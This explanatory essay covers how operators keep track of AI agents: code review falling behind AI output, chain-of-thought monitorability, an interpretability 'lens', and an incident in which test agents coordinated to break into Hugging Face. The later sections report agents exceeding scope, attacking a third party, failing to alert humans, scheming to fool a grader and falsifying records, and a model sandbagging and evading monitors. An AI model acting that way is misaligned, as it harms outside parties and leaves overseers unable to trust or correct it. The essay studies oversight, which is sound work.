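Five physicists checked the Yang–Mills proof, which was a single result, but most operators have to keep up with many pieces of work alone. How much they can follow depends on how much their agents produce, whether they can trust the agents' written reasoning, and how much of the model's internal processing anyone can put into words.

### The volume of work

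He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a medium-sized software company that encouraged its staff to use AI and set no limit on their spending on it. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling code changes per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all changes as written by AI.

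Developers normally have someone else review a change before it becomes part of the product. He and his colleagues counted these reviews in the company's records. They first removed automated accounts, which produced about 38% of the entries, by looking for telltale usernames and repetitive text and checking doubtful cases by hand. They then separated reviews with a written comment from silent approvals, which had none.

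The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at around half. Over the same period, the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages understate the shift, because the company was also handling 3.1 times as many changes. The table shows the effect for every 100 changes in early 2025, assuming the higher shares still applied then.

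| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People were therefore reviewing far more code than before. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, and each handled about twice as many changes. But the number of changes that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold.

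The problem seems to be the total amount of code, rather than people approving AI-written code with little scrutiny. Among changes by the same author in the same month, and after adjusting for size, those written by AI were about as likely to get a human review as the others. They also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports something similar for public AI projects at 224 organisations. The review rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower than for other changes, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. This suggests a few very productive people account for most of the gap. For the group the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before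 any AI-written changes were detectable, so agents can't fully explain the low rate.

At the software company, the usual measures of quality changed little. He and colleagues describe the merge rate, the share of proposed changes that the company accepted, as essentially flat, although it declined from 91% to 85%. The revert rate, the share of changes that undid an earlier change, fell slightly. It should have risen if agents had been adding a lot of code that obviously didn't work, so quality probably didn't collapse suddenly.

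Neither the merge rate nor the revert rate is good evidence about damage that takes longer to appear. Lenient reviewers can keep the merge rate high regardless of the code's quality. A revert happens only after somebody notices a fault and traces it to a particular change, which may take years if the fault is a rarely exploited security hole.

The rates at which changes are accepted and undone are even weaker evidence that anyone understands the code. Suppose agents write a payment system that works perfectly and nobody reads it. The company accepts every change and undoes none, so both rates look excellent. A year later it wants to change how refunds work, and no employee knows where to start. Counting reviews doesn't show whether anyone understands the code either, since a reviewer may read every line without commenting, or comment only on a variable name.

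### Whether the written reasoning can be trusted

An operator who has no time to read an agent's code could read its chain of thought instead, or have software search it for signs of trouble. This text should be informative because, on hard problems, it is part of the calculation. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many steps it can carry out before writing something. To go further, it has to write intermediate results and read them back.

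An Anthropic experiment supports this. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suppressed some of the internal activity that carries a model's intermediate ideas. This reduced the model's performance on school mathematics problems much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

But a model's chain of thought may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe the reasoning that produced the answer. On an easy task, a model can do all the reasoning in its layers without writing any of it down. On a harder task, the text has to help the model reach the answer, but it doesn't have to be honest or complete, because training usually rewards the result. Developers can make this worse by penalising chains of thought that mention bad behaviour, because a model can reduce the penalty by continuing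 the behaviour without mentioning it.

Suppose an operator asks an agent to repair a program that fails a test, and the agent changes the test instead. The operator can step in if the agent writes in its chain of thought that it can't find the fault and will change the test. But if the agent writes that the test was out of date, the operator may be more misled than if there had been no chain of thought to read.

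Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that reading chains of thought was a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents. Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote the paper, as Gizmodo pointed out when OpenAI released a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor.

That model was GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. It could also sometimes carry out sabotage tasks that the company's internal monitors missed. The model card calls the loss of monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

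OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides a second meaning in ordinary-looking text, and concludes that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument about intermediate results, since a model that has to write down its steps has fewer ways to hide them from a reader.

OpenAI also says that these results mostly come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security rules less often than Sol. A new test measured whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when facing a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and Astra never did.

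Astra may well be both better behaved and harder to monitor. Both can be true because the evasion tests measure what it can do when told to, while the other test measures what it does unprompted. But the 0% score is reassuring only if Astra would behave the same way outside a test, and its less readable chain of thought makes that harder to judge. The chain of thought is one of the main places to look for signs that the model knew it was being tested, and those signs are easier to miss if it writes down less of what it is doing.

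### What researchers can read inside the model

Researchers can also look for ideas that a model uses but doesn't write down. Gurnee and colleagues built a tool for this, the Jacobian lens, and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Let h stand for the model's activations at one position in the text. The lens measures how a small change to h at layer ℓ affects the activations at the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones, and averages the effect over a thousand texts:

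J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The model already has a table of numbers, W, that turns its final activations into a score for every possible next token. The lens uses the same table to read an earlier layer:

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the results into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are the ones the activations make the model more likely to produce, now or later. Averaging over many texts is important because it removes effects specific to one text and leaves the ideas the model could report in general.

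For example, the researchers gave the model the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. That alone doesn't prove the model used the idea, so the researchers swapped the part of the activations that stood for "spider" with the part for "ant" and changed nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

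They repeated this with 50 questions that had a similar unspoken middle step. After the swap, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 gave the answer that matched the new idea 70% of the time, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 54% of the time.

The researchers next tested whether these representations were special, or whether any activity connected with the idea would do. They used a separate method to find the activity for each middle step, then split it into the part the lens could read and the rest. Exchanging the readable part changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. When they also stopped the remainder from altering the readable part in later layers, exchanging the remainder changed the answer in only 6% of trials. This is strong evidence that the model's reasoning on these questions relies mostly on ideas it could put into words.

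Researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and exchanged its internal ideas of Spanish and French. The model then named the language as French and offered Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. It evidently had the same information in another form, which the exchange didn't change, and used that to continue the passage.

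The lens makes only a small part of the model's activations readable. About 25 of its word representations are active at a time, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. How much they contribute to the model's behaviour depends on the task, so the 10% figure doesn't measure it. Their share of the reasoning is much larger on questions like the one about the spider, and close to zero for keeping a sentence grammatical. Anthropic says in its summary that these representations play no part in most of what a language model does.

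Even where the lens works, it produces only a list of words. If "spider" is on the list, it shows which animal the model was representing, but not how the model got from webs to spiders. The basic method also misses ideas that take more than one token to name, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise.

The lens can still reveal things an operator would want to know. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed the words "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests of ordinary models, it showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. Removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. This is a good reason to be careful with test scores, including Astra's 0%, though Gurnee and colleagues did not study Astra.

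Few operators can use any of this yet, because the lens needs access to the model's activations, which companies don't normally give customers for their leading models. Outsiders can try it on models with published weights, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* does with a small example.

### The Hugging Face incident

The largest test so far of what people can learn from agents' records followed an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well tens of thousands of agents could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face.

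Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. Their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, shows that there had been a warning on 4 July, when agents' traffic caused an outage in an internal store of software packages. OpenAI began a security investigation the next day and paused some tests. It dealt with a weakness that had given agents administrator access, and on 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages agents had been leaving there.

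OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents were communicating through the new store. The attack on Hugging Face grew rapidly on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. The message board stayed in use after that, and the copy OpenAI made on 20 July has entries up to 19 July.

No agent alerted a person. Wijk and colleagues used software to search all the transcripts for agents that considered doing so, and found between three and six. One wrote that reporting exposed passwords was not its task.

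The investigators had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts with complete chains of thought, so they could study the agents' motives, or at least the reasons the agents wrote down. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60% seem to have mainly wanted to know how the program that scored the test worked, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other attempts. An outsider without these records might have guessed that the agents broke in to steal the test answers.

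The reason was the agents' mistaken belief about how they would be scored. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the required way, and within hours the agents had found a way to get the answers without solving them. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained answers. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected. Nobody could have worked this out from the damage at Hugging Face.

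The chains of thought also show that many agents recognised the attack was outside their task. Some hesitated, and at least one refused to take part, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The investigators don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how training had produced this behaviour, the company's safeguards, and the company's own investigation. The records are also not entirely reliable, because agents had falsified some of the recorded output in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments, but they might have missed a more convincing forgery.

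More basically, nobody could read all the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens. A two-million-token transcript is about 1.5 million words, which would take a person 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 65 years of full-time work.

Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 in free credits. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also built on Sol. The investigators saw no sign that Sol lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. The broad account of the motives is probably right, because it rests on many transcripts and on messages that agents wrote to one another. The percentages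 are much less certain, because an agent did the sorting and the investigators had no time to check it carefully.

Understanding an incident afterwards doesn't help to stop it. For that, people need

time to notice + time to understand enough + time to act < time until the damage is done

For five days, a new message or file appeared on the message board about every six seconds on average. About two days passed between the attack's rapid growth and Hugging Face shutting the agents out. The investigators' report came out on 26 August, more than six weeks later, and METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Wiener warned about this kind of delay in 1960.

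Operators can sometimes act effectively with very little understanding. Hugging Face, for example, could cut off the agents without knowing why they had come. Acting on a partial understanding is risky, though. In response to the outage, OpenAI closed off one route to administrator access, but agents could still use the new store to leave each other messages.

OpenAI says it has since isolated its agents more strictly and now monitors everything they do, including their chains of thought. Isolation, if it holds, can work even if nobody understands the agents. Automated monitors could keep up with a message every six seconds, which no person could do for long. But these monitors depend partly on what agents write about their intentions, and Astra has already shown that it can sometimes get past them.
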